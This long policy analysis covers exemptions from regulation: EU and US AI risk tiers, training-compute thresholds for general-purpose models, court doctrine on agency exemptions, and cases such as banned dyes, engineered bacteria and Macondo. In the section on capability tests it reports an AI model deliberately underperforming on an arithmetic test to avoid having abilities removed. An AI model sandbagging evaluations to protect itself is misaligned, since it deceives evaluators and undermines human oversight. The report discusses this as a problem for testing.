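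European providers will face stricter rules than New York employers. They will have to write down their reasons for claiming an exemption and register the system, and using a human reviewer will not remove it from the high-risk tier. These rules address the main weakness in New York, where an employer could exempt itself without leaving a record. But the EU also leaves the first decision to the provider, which saves money by choosing the exemption, and EU authorities may be no better at checking than New York's were.

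### Small firms and scarce inspectors

One argument for a large low-risk tier is that complying with the high-risk requirements is expensive. In 2021 the Commission estimated that meeting them would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification would add another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of about 5 to 9% of the price. But a company also needs a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for design, testing and corrections. In a study for the Commission, the think tank CEPS and its partners estimated that setting one up from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000.

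A large company can spread the cost of review over many products. A start-up with ten employees may give up, and if its product was harmless, customers lose something useful without becoming any safer. The EU reduced this problem in 2026 by letting all small and medium-sized firms, rather than only the very smallest, use a simpler quality system. This targeted remedy lowers the cost of review without declaring any product harmless.

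Light tiers also save inspectors' time, which is a strong argument for keeping the list of high-risk uses short. If national authorities had to examine every chatbot and photo filter, they would have less time for software that decides who gets a loan or a job. The delays that led the EU to postpone its rules suggest some countries are not ready to supervise even the high-risk tier. New York's inspectors seem to have missed most of the likely violations at just 32 companies under a law that covers a single use, and a broader law would probably have made their work worse.

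If inspections are rare, honest classification depends on the penalties, which can be weak for small firms. A company with €5 million in annual turnover faces a maximum fine of 3%, or €150,000. That is less than the lowest estimate for setting up a full quality system, so the company could save money by misclassifying its product even if it was sure to be caught. The comparison is rough, because the simpler system should cost less, and an authority can order a company to withdraw its product, which may hurt more than a fine. In 2026 the European Union extended the lower cap on fines to somewhat larger companies.

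Authorities could make up for part of this with random checks, which the register makes easy. By the rule of three, if an authority checked 300 randomly chosen self-exempted systems and found no misclassifications, it could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the register was misclassified. If it found 30 errors, it would know that the exemption needed tighter wording or more inspectors. The sample would miss companies that never registered, but New York's officials had no list to sample from.

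## Compute thresholds for general-purpose AI models

For the general-purpose models behind chatbots, lawmakers in the EU, California and New York set thresholds based on training compute instead of a list of uses. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Models below the relevant threshold are exempt from the strictest duties.

Compute thresholds are attractive mainly because developers know roughly how much compute a model will need before they train it, since they have to reserve the chips in advance. Nobody can test the model's abilities until it exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favors compute thresholds partly because they let regulators act before dangerous abilities emerge. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring compute, and data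 center operators may be able to check a developer's figure.

### The current lines

| Law | Line | Position of a model below it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than $10^{23}$ FLOP, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | Usually no duties as a general-purpose model |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than $10^{25}$ FLOP | Documentation and copyright duties only, unless the Commission designates it |
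| California's SB 53 | More than $10^{26}$ FLOP; heavier duties if the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million | No duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | The same as California's | No duties |

The EU presumes that a model above its $10^{25}$ threshold is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". The provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, an online text of the procedure, the provider must notify officials within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can learn this before training starts.

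The provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the burden of proof on the provider, whose duties continue while officials decide. A provider can't rebut the presumption by promising good safeguards, because a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk.

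The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. Designation makes the exemption less rigid, but officials have to find the model themselves, because at present providers only have to notify the Commission of models that meet the threshold.

Crossing $10^{25}$ also removes two other exemptions, because neither applies to a model with systemic risk. The first normally lets developers of free, open-source models skip some of the paperwork. The second, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), can exempt some models used only inside a company from all of the rules.

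The Commission's non-binding guidelines set a threshold of $10^{23}$ FLOP to indicate which models count as general-purpose at all. A model below it still counts if it is unusually versatile, and a program that only transcribes speech doesn't count even if its developer used $10^{24}$ FLOP to train it.

A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the company can't find out or estimate the original training compute, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other.

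In California, every developer of a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP must publish information about its models, and those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York amended its law in 2026 to match. The amendment replaced a compute-spending test with the revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the law does not cover companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them.

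### Estimating compute for two models

For most large language models, the standard estimate is

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and $D$ is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The 6 arises because each token requires about two operations per parameter when the model makes a prediction and four more when the training program corrects it.

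Meta released two versions of its Llama 3.1 model in July 2024 that fall on opposite sides of the EU line. The smaller has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}.$$

The larger has 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (405 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}.$$

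The larger model's training compute is almost four times the EU threshold but well below the American one. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 111 billion parameters to reach the EU threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP and 1.1 trillion to reach the American threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP.

Meta used six times as much compute for the larger model but reported MMLU scores of 88.6% for the larger and 86.0% for the smaller. MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, is too easy to separate strong models well, so these scores understate the gap, but the models still differ much less in ability than in legal status.

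The European Commission accepts compute estimates that, in the provider's best judgment, are within 30% of the true figure. A model estimated at $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP could therefore be slightly over the $10^{25}$ threshold. This is a minor concern because models do not change abruptly at exactly that point. Regulators' reliance on figures reported by developers is more serious. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check them.

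### What the numbers rested on

When negotiators settled on a threshold of $10^{25}$ in December 2023, European officials said it should cover the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. They added that people did not yet understand the capabilities of models above it well enough. Because the threshold roughly marked the limit of people's experience with such models, it is a defensible place to start asking questions, but the officials had no data showing that risk rises sharply there.

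The American threshold had even less evidence behind it. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set $10^{26}$ as a provisional threshold for reporting to the government, until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition. No publicly known model had reached it. California legislators copied the number into SB 1047, which also required a training cost above $100 million, according to the California State Assembly. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024 and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept the $10^{26}$ figure.

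The Commission published the most evidence for its lowest threshold. It estimated that training eight widely used models with about 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters took between $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ and $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a draft had proposed $10^{22}$, but officials raised the figure after consultation. They had decided that some of their original examples were unrepresentative because academics and nonprofits had trained them purely for research.

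All this evidence concerns how much compute developers use, not how much harm their models do. When the FDA set its packaging threshold, it could consult the measured potencies of 477 carcinogens. Lawmakers had no comparable data relating compute to harm, and could hardly have collected any for models nobody had trained yet.

### Ways to get more ability from less compute

Developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

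In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics contest for high school students. OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models, scored 79.2%. DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the standard formula, that training took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. A contest score doesn't measure danger, but a regulator looking for the most advanced models would have wanted to examine R1, and could not have identified it by the compute threshold alone.

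R1 also shows how much ability developers can add after the main training. V3 had scored 39.2% on the same contest. For R1, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and the training program rewards successful attempts. By DeepSeek's figures, this additional training took about 5% as much chip time as training V3. European and Californian rules count such training, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) confirms for California, but a 5% increase in compute will rarely push a model over a threshold, even if the model's score doubles.

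As developers spend more on reinforcement learning, the simple formula may also lead them to underestimate training compute if they count only the tokens in the original training data. That count omits the tokens the model generates in its own attempts.

With distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Under the EU guidelines, the cheaper model's compute total need not include the compute used to train the stronger one. It does include the compute used to generate training examples that aren't public, including those the developer discards. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, calls it technically infeasible to isolate the compute used to generate the part of a synthetic dataset that ends up in training. If so, the official total for a distilled model may be largely a guess.

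Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues showed in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025) how little compute distillation can take. They took a model with 32.5 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba and trained it on 1,000 problems with solutions from a Google model. This took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The training raised the number of AIME problems the model solved from 8 to 15 out of 30. It solved 17 when the researchers made it reason for longer.

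If the chips ran at half their peak speed, the extra training took about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. Training the original model had taken about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$, so the modification was roughly 100,000 times too small to meet the EU's one-third test. The European Commission reasons that small modifications rarely change a model much, and that the original developer can allow for them in its own risk assessment. But Alibaba's model was below $10^{25}$, so Alibaba would not have needed to assess systemic risk either. Thirty problems are a small sample, so the gain from 15 to 17 could be luck, though the gain from 8 to 15 is harder to dismiss.

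Longer reasoning is a different kind of gap because the model spends more time on each question after training, which adds nothing to the training compute that thresholds count. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists longer reasoning among four ways to reach frontier abilities below a threshold. The others are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and enlarging a model after its initial training.

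New York's original law covered a distilled model if the compute for it cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the amended definition has only the $10^{26}$ test. The original clause would not have covered the s1 model, which cost almost nothing to train, but it would have covered larger attempts to copy a leading model.

### Whether to raise or lower the line

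Most critics agree that the lines are out of date, but they disagree about the direction of the error. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the growth in training compute for the leading models at a doubling about every six months. If that pace held for the three years after December 2023, a line that kept its position relative to the leaders would now be 64 times higher:

$$10^{25} \times 2^{36/6} = 6.4 \times 10^{26}.$$

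To keep covering models with the same ability, the line would have to fall instead. Using the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated, it would now be

$$10^{25} \times 2^{-36/8} \approx 4.4 \times 10^{23}.$$

Both results extrapolate older trends and could be far off, but they differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on the purpose of the law. The EU defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise its threshold. California's law defines catastrophic risk by a fixed amount of damage, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in losses, according to ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). If a certain ability is enough to cause that damage, the threshold should fall as models need less compute to reach that ability.

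A reasonable reply is that by the time a small developer can afford to train a model with a given ability, larger developers have usually had it for a year or two, and defenders have had time to prepare. A hacking tool is less dangerous once companies have used similar tools to fix their software. This reply is weaker for biological weapons, because society can't update people's immune systems the way a company updates its software.

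France and Germany have pressed for a higher EU threshold to spare their companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The European Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). In April, it still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The threshold was still $10^{25}$ in the July 27, 2026 text of *Article 51* (European Commission).

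### The case for a crude first filter

The best defense of a compute threshold is that it only has to identify which models deserve a closer look. The website Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million models, most of them small or lightly modified, and no regulator could test them all. Estimating a model's training compute takes a minute, because it only requires multiplying three numbers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year, so the burden on the rest of the industry is small.

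The shortage of staff strengthens this argument. When the Commission gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, the unit that evaluates the models had 36 people (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If tens of models are above the compute threshold, that is only one or two people per model.

*The California Report* accepts compute as an initial filter that regulators should not use alone. A filter should let through few dangerous cases, even if it stops many harmless ones, because a later check can release those. The EU's design partly works this way, since it allows both rebuttal and designation. The American laws use compute to define which models they cover, so a model trained with $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP is outside them however capable it is, and their definitions give officials no way to include it.

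Supporters also say that regulators can update a threshold easily. The Commission can change its figure without new legislation, and the AI Act requires it to do so when necessary, but it has not yet done so despite three years of rapid progress. In California, only the legislature can change the threshold. Legislators removed the attorney general's power to make adjustments by regulation, according to the California State Assembly. The state's technology department can only review the definitions each year and recommend updates, according to the National Law Review.

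### Revenue, users and capability tests

Revenue is easy to verify, and a revenue test spares companies that can't afford compliance staff, but a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's sales. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product to sell. At $2 per hour for a chip running at 40% of its peak speed, $10^{26}$ FLOP costs about $140 million. Such a company could pay for that training run many times over and still avoid California's heavier duties. *The California Report* advised against generic tests based on the developer, but legislators adopted a revenue test and raised its threshold from $100 million to $500 million during drafting. Smaller companies that train models above $10^{26}$ FLOP still have to publish information about them, which limits the damage.

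The number of users matters because a mistake in a popular model can affect millions of people, and compute doesn't measure that reach. The EU already treats reach as one ground for designation, and its research center has studied the criterion further, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). But a threshold based only on users would exempt every model before release and any model that a company keeps for its own staff. It could also exempt a model that has few users but could help someone make a biological weapon, where one user may be enough to cause the harm. Nobody can reliably count the users of a model that people download and run on their own computers.

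Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use them to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes. Such tests would have flagged R1 despite its low compute. But in these companies' frameworks, the developer chooses the threshold and usually runs the tests, so it has the same conflict of interest as any company that classifies its own product.

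Tests can also wrongly exempt a model whose abilities the testers fail to bring out. Someone who tested Alibaba's model before Muennighoff and colleagues trained it would have seen it solve 8 problems and could have missed how close it was to solving 17. Models also sometimes underperform on purpose. In 2024 Apollo Research found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately gave wrong answers on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead to some of its abilities being removed. Careful testers can reduce both problems by fine-tuning the model, giving it tools and letting it reason for longer, but this takes weeks of skilled work for each model, so regulators who rely on such tests still need a quick way to choose which models to test.

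## How courts test an exemption

Opponents of an exemption can often challenge it in court. Judges usually ask whether Congress gave the agency the power to make the exemption and whether the agency explained it adequately, rather than deciding for themselves whether the technology is safe. If the agency ignored important evidence or its explanation doesn't fit the facts, a court can set the decision aside as "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions. The ruling is therefore not reliable evidence of whether the technology is safe.

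### The de minimis doctrine

In *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained when an agency may create an exception for small cases that the statute doesn't contain, as many statutes don't. Companies in areas where the air was still clean needed a permit before changing a large plant in a way that increased its emissions, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applied this rule only to increases of at least 100 or 250 tons a year, depending on the type of plant. The court held that the statute covered every increase except trivial ones.

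Judge Harold Leventhal described two acceptable grounds for an exemption. First, an agency can usually exempt a case if regulating it would "yield a gain of trivial or no value", unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid" (quoted by the D.C. Circuit in *Public Citizen v. Young*, 1987). Second, an agency can plead administrative necessity, meaning it can't possibly do everything the statute requires. The burden of proof is especially heavy if the agency makes this plea before trying to do so.

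An agency may not use the de minimis doctrine merely because it thinks the costs of regulation exceed the benefits. This is stricter than the earlier break-even test. In the example of 1,000 planned projects, reviewing each one would have cost $200,000 and prevented $162,500 of expected harm, so an economist would exempt the class. But $162,500 is not trivial, so a court applying *Alabama Power* would not accept a de minimis exemption. Congress can let an agency weigh costs against benefits, and often does, but the agency can't give itself that power.

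The EPA responded in 1980 by setting a separate threshold for each pollutant, including 40 tons a year for sulfur dioxide, 0.6 tons for lead and 0.0004 tons, or less than a pound, for beryllium. These thresholds reflect the danger of each substance much better than a single threshold for all of them could.

The EPA later argued that it would be impossible to apply the statute's permit thresholds to greenhouse gases. Factories emit so much carbon dioxide that the thresholds of 100 and 250 tons would have raised construction permit applications from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000. The agency therefore substituted thresholds of 75,000 and 100,000 tons. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the EPA could not rewrite numbers that Congress had put in the statute. But the Court also ruled that greenhouse gases alone did not make a plant subject to the permit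 requirement, which spared the agency the extra workload.

### A cancer risk of 1 in 19 billion

In 1986 the FDA approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for cosmetics applied to the skin. Both had caused cancer in laboratory animals. Using cautious assumptions, a panel of government scientists estimated the lifetime cancer risk at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red. The FDA called the risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk" and claimed an inherent power to overlook them.

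The D.C. Circuit accepted the estimates and agreed that the risks were trivial. For comparison, it cited an industry calculation that eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin, a natural carcinogen, every 250 days carries a risk of one in a million. It still ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance", because the Delaney Clause of the 1960 law on color additives forbade the agency to approve any dye found to cause cancer in people or animals. For other hazards, the same law told officials to consider factors such as likely exposure. A House committee had also considered and rejected a proposal from scientists to let officials permit minute amounts of a carcinogen.

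The judges recognized that the rule could make people less safe. A company that can't use a carcinogenic dye with a risk of 1 in 20 million may switch to one that is toxic in another way and has a risk of 1 in 10 million. The exemption also wouldn't have saved the FDA any work, since officials had to run animal tests and then a detailed risk assessment to learn that the risk was trivial.

The FDA's one-in-a-million threshold would have exempted both dyes, but the difference between them is clearer across the whole population. In the worst case, if all 240 million Americans of the time had used the orange dye, there would have been about a 1% chance of even one extra cancer over their lifetimes. The same calculation for the red dye gives about 27 extra cancers.

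The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, and the FDA banned the two dyes in 1988. In January 2025 the agency applied the same clause to Red No. 3, another dye involved in the litigation, and revoked its approval for food and drugs taken by mouth. High doses had caused cancer in male rats, although the FDA said the dye does not cause cancer in humans by the same mechanism.

The FDA has more freedom with packaging. In *Monsanto v. Kennedy* (1979), the D.C. Circuit said that the agency could disregard a chemical if only a negligible amount migrated into food. The FDA's 0.5 ppb threshold builds on that ruling.

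### The first release of engineered bacteria

Courts are less predictable when Congress has left room for an exemption and the parties dispute the evidence. In 1982 two scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for permission to spray genetically altered bacteria on potatoes, tomatoes and beans. The ordinary bacteria trigger frost on leaves, and the scientists hoped the altered ones would displace them and protect the crops. Nobody had deliberately released genetically engineered organisms outdoors before.

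An NIH advisory committee first voted 7 to 5, with two abstentions, to recommend approving the test. The director asked for further consideration, and the scientists cut the number of test sites from six to one. The committee then voted 19 to 0 in favor, and the director approved the test after finding "no significant risk".

NIH's 1983 decision was weakest on the possibility that the bacteria would spread. In 1976, in its only environmental impact statement on genetic engineering, NIH had warned that ending an experiment would not stop an organism that had already escaped. Yet the record of the 1983 decision contained only one sentence on the subject, taken almost word for word from the scientists' application. According to that sentence, wind or insects might carry some bacteria away, but few living cells would travel and natural processes would limit their survival.

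In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit held that NIH's review of an experiment with bacteria was inadequate and blocked the experiment until NIH completed a proper environmental assessment. NIH had estimated how many bacteria might escape but had not considered what effects they might have. A small enough amount of a chemical may be sufficient evidence that its effect will be small, but bacteria can multiply, so a small initial number is weaker evidence.

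The D.C. Circuit narrowed the lower court's ruling by lifting its ban on NIH approving any other release. The appeals court did not find that the bacteria were dangerous, and there was a fair argument that they weren't, because similar bacteria that don't trigger frost arise through natural mutation.

The EPA soon took over much of this work. In March 1986 a federal court upheld the agency's permit for the company Advanced Genetic Sciences to test altered bacteria, finding that the permit complied with the federal pesticide law (*Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1986). The company sprayed strawberries in April 1987. Lindow's team treated potatoes a few days later, nearly three years after first planned, partly because of local opposition. Monitoring found little spread beyond the plots, and the company never brought the engineered bacteria to market. The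 original prediction was probably right, but NIH had not done the work to support it.

### Evidence gathered after the decision

In August 2002, President George W. Bush told federal agencies to speed up work that reduces wildfire risk. On September 11, the deputy chief of the Forest Service announced plans for a categorical exclusion covering the removal of brush and trees on up to 1,000 acres and planned burns on up to 4,500 acres. The deputy chief also asked regional offices for data, saying the agency would use it for "supporting a categorical exclusion".

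The offices surveyed 2,500 projects covering more than 2.5 million acres, a far longer record than any new technology has. The Forest Service concluded that such projects had no significant effects, individually or cumulatively, and created the exclusion in June 2003 after receiving 39,000 comments.

In *Sierra Club v. Bosworth* (2007), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled the exclusion unlawful, partly because the agency had collected its evidence after choosing its conclusion. The evidence therefore could not have informed the choice.

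The other main reason was cumulative effects. About 3% of the surveyed projects had caused temporary damage such as erosion or muddied streams, which the Forest Service dismissed as localized and minor. The Ninth Circuit replied that the effects of several such projects in one watershed might not be minor. The agency projected that officials could use the exclusion on more than 1.2 million acres a year, but admitted that it had never analyzed the combined effects. It had listed precautions that would reduce the damage, but the exclusion did not require them.

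The objection about timing is reasonable but can be taken too far. Agencies usually have some idea of what they want to do before they collect data, just as scientists start with a hypothesis. The important question is whether bad results would have changed the decision, and the deputy chief's wording suggested that they would not have.

The court ordered the Forest Service to stop using the exclusion until the agency had properly assessed it. In 2014 and 2018, Congress created exclusions by statute for certain forest projects of up to 3,000 acres.

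In 2006 the Tenth Circuit, which covers several Rocky Mountain and plains states, upheld a smaller exclusion that let the Forest Service salvage dead and dying trees on up to 250 acres. The cases are hard to compare, because the Tenth Circuit also used a stricter test, which required challengers to show that the exclusion would be invalid in all circumstances.

### The radio-frequency limits of 1996

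An exemption can also become outdated. In 1996 the FCC set limits on human exposure to radio waves from phones, antennas and other equipment. Under NEPA, applicants whose equipment stayed below these limits generally did not have to prepare an environmental assessment. The limits protect people from a known hazard, the heating of body tissue. Scientists disagree about whether weaker radio waves cause other harm.

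In 2013 the FCC asked whether the limits were still adequate, given newer research and the spread of wireless devices. It closed the inquiry in December 2019 without changing them. Critics had submitted studies that reported effects on memory, sperm and the nervous system at exposures below the limits. The FCC relied mainly on three FDA statements, which said in general terms that the evidence did not show harm or justify new limits. It also noted that no health agency had asked for stricter limits.

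In *Environmental Health Trust v. Federal Communications Commission* (2021), the D.C. Circuit ruled, over a partial dissent, that the FCC had not adequately explained why it kept the limits. The FDA had never explained why it found the studies unpersuasive, so the FCC could not justify its decision just by repeating the FDA's conclusion. The FCC could not rely on other agencies' silence either, because those agencies might not have looked at the evidence. The FCC had also ignored a letter from the Interior Department about possible harm to migratory birds.

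The court upheld the FCC's position on cancer because the agency had responded to the main animal studies on that question. The court did not decide that radiation below the limits was harmful, and the FCC could have kept every limit if it had given adequate reasons.

The ruling is relevant to agencies that borrow each other's categorical exclusions. The D.C. Circuit wrote that when one agency adopts another's unreasoned analysis, "two wrongs do not make a right." Section 109 of NEPA now expressly allows agencies to adopt each other's exclusions, so a court might not require a new justification. But a challenger could still argue that the original exclusion was never adequately justified.

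The FCC was slow to act on the ruling. In April 2026 the Environmental Health Trust, which had brought the case, was still asking it to comply, as Dreid (2026) reported in *Feds Pressed On RFK Jr.'s Call To Study Cell Emission Risks*. The FCC's draft order of September 2026 would reduce the role of NEPA by treating most wireless deployments as outside the statute unless the antenna structure had to be registered. PEER had warned that dropping NEPA reviews would also stop the exposure rules from applying to most deployments, while the Chamber of Commerce maintained that those rules would stay in place.

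### Seven County and Loper Bright

Two recent Supreme Court decisions affect future challenges. The first, *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), abolished Chevron deference, a forty-year-old rule that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may still find the agency's view persuasive. An agency that can't show that an effect is trivial can still argue that the statute is ambiguous and that its exemption is a reasonable interpretation, but that argument is much weaker than it was before the decision.

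*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) favors agencies. The case concerned a planned 88-mile railroad to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. Federal officials had written a 3,600-page impact statement, but the D.C. Circuit faulted them for not studying the additional drilling and refining the railroad might cause. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It told judges to defer substantially to an agency's choices about what to study and how deeply, as long as they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness" (quoted by the FCC). It also held that agencies need not consider the effects of projects separate in time or place from the one under review.

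The two decisions can apply quite differently, as orbital data centers show. If the FCC had found that large satellite constellations normally have no significant effect, judges would have deferred considerably to that prediction. The agency instead ruled that NEPA doesn't cover operations in space. That is largely a question of what the statute means, so judges can form their own view.

The division isn't always clear, because Congress can give an agency discretion by statute. NEPA defines a major federal action as one that the agency "determines" is subject to substantial federal control, and a categorical exclusion as a class of actions that the agency "has determined" is normally harmless. *Loper Bright* allows Congress to grant such discretion, so judges would check that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion and reasoned sensibly.

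*Seven County* does not settle how much deference an exclusion deserves, because it concerned a full impact statement of 3,600 pages, whereas an agency relying on an exclusion may have written almost nothing. Agencies must still explain their decisions reasonably. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the FCC in 2021 even though it described its own review as "highly deferential". In December 2024, a court also vacated the 2020 rule on edited plants, partly because officials had not addressed a contrary study.

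The part of *Bosworth* about cumulative effects is now weaker because the Ninth Circuit relied on regulations that CEQ has since withdrawn, and the 2023 definition of an exclusion no longer mentions cumulative effects. The court's objection to choosing a conclusion before collecting the evidence depends less on those regulations, and opponents of the reactor exclusion could raise it too.

Whether agencies can combine exclusions is also unsettled. In *Friends of the Inyo v. US Forest Service* (2024), officials had used one exclusion for drilling at a gold exploration project in California and another for restoring the land afterward. The Ninth Circuit ruled that they could not combine the two when neither covered the whole project. Legal Planet's *NEPA in the Ninth* (2024) complained that the federal courts seemed unaware of the 2023 amendments. CEQ's 2026 memorandum, which Greenberg Traurig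 describes as partly a response to *Seven County*, lets agencies apply several exclusions to one action, but it can't overrule a court.

*Marin Audubon Society v. FAA*, a November 2024 ruling, may matter more for technologies that grow quickly. Federal officials had excluded a plan for sightseeing flights over national parks near San Francisco from environmental review, arguing that it would not increase existing air traffic. The D.C. Circuit rejected this reasoning because nobody had studied the effects of the existing flights. By the same logic, an agency that had approved thousands of satellites without a study could not treat them as a harmless baseline for approving more. The decision came before *Seven County*, however, and judges might now be more forgiving of agencies.

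### Whether judges should second-guess predictions

The argument for deference is strongest when a prediction depends on specialized science. Judges have little training in microbiology or reactor physics, and different judges may reach opposite conclusions from the same studies. Lawsuits also take time even when the agency wins, and officials who fear losing may write thousands of unnecessary pages. The Supreme Court gave this as a reason for its ruling in *Seven County*.

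The Supreme Court had already taken a similar view of nuclear waste. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), it considered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that a permanent underground repository would release no radiation once sealed. The D.C. Circuit had rejected this assumption because many experts thought the matter uncertain. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that judges should defer most to an agency when it makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The commission had acknowledged the uncertainty and balanced this assumption with pessimistic ones, including that all the radioactive gases in the waste would escape before the repository was sealed. The United States still has no permanent repository for spent fuel from commercial reactors, so nobody has been able to test the prediction.

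Supporters of closer scrutiny reply that an agency is most likely to be guessing when a technology is new. In *Heckler*, the D.C. Circuit noted that Congress had named "new and expanding technological advances" among its concerns when it passed NEPA. If an agency also skips public comment, a lawsuit may be the first chance anyone outside the government has to make it answer an objection.

Judges don't need to be scientists to check whether an agency has addressed a known hazard. The court needed no expertise in bacteria to see that NIH had identified a hazard in 1976 and then discussed it in only one borrowed sentence in 1983. Estimating how serious the hazard was would have been much harder, and the court left that to NIH. It is reasonable for judges to insist that an agency address known hazards while deferring to its estimate of how serious they are.

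Choosing a remedy is harder. Blocking the Berkeley experiment gave NIH a strong reason to do the missing work, but it delayed research that was probably harmless. In the radio-frequency case, the court left the 1996 limits in force while the FCC prepared a better explanation. That avoided disrupting the wireless industry but gave the FCC little reason to hurry.

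## Exempted technologies that later proved consequential

Judges usually review an agency's reasons for an exemption long before the technology's effects are known. Four technologies that American officials or legislators exempted from review now have a longer track record: deepwater oil drilling, hydraulic fracturing, the fluorinated chemicals known as PFAS, and large satellite constellations. These cases stand out because they went badly or grew very large, so they can show how exemptions fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

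### BP's Macondo well

In March and April 2009, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which then regulated offshore drilling, approved BP's plan to explore for oil at its Macondo site in the Gulf of Mexico without writing an environmental assessment. It relied on a categorical exclusion from the 1980s that did not cover "relatively untested deepwater" or "new or unusual technology", according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service’s National Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010). Companies had drilled at least 330 wells in more than 1,000 feet of water by 1986 and 3,754 by 2010, so officials had some reason to treat deepwater as tested.

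The officials had also considered the risk of a spill. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill* counts four occasions on which the agency addressed the well's effects, in two impact statements, an environmental assessment and the exclusion itself. But the spills they considered were much smaller than the one that happened. The impact statement for the Gulf leases considered spills of more than 1,000 and more than 10,000 barrels. The Washington Post reported in May 2010 that one assessment put the most likely large spill at 4,600 barrels.

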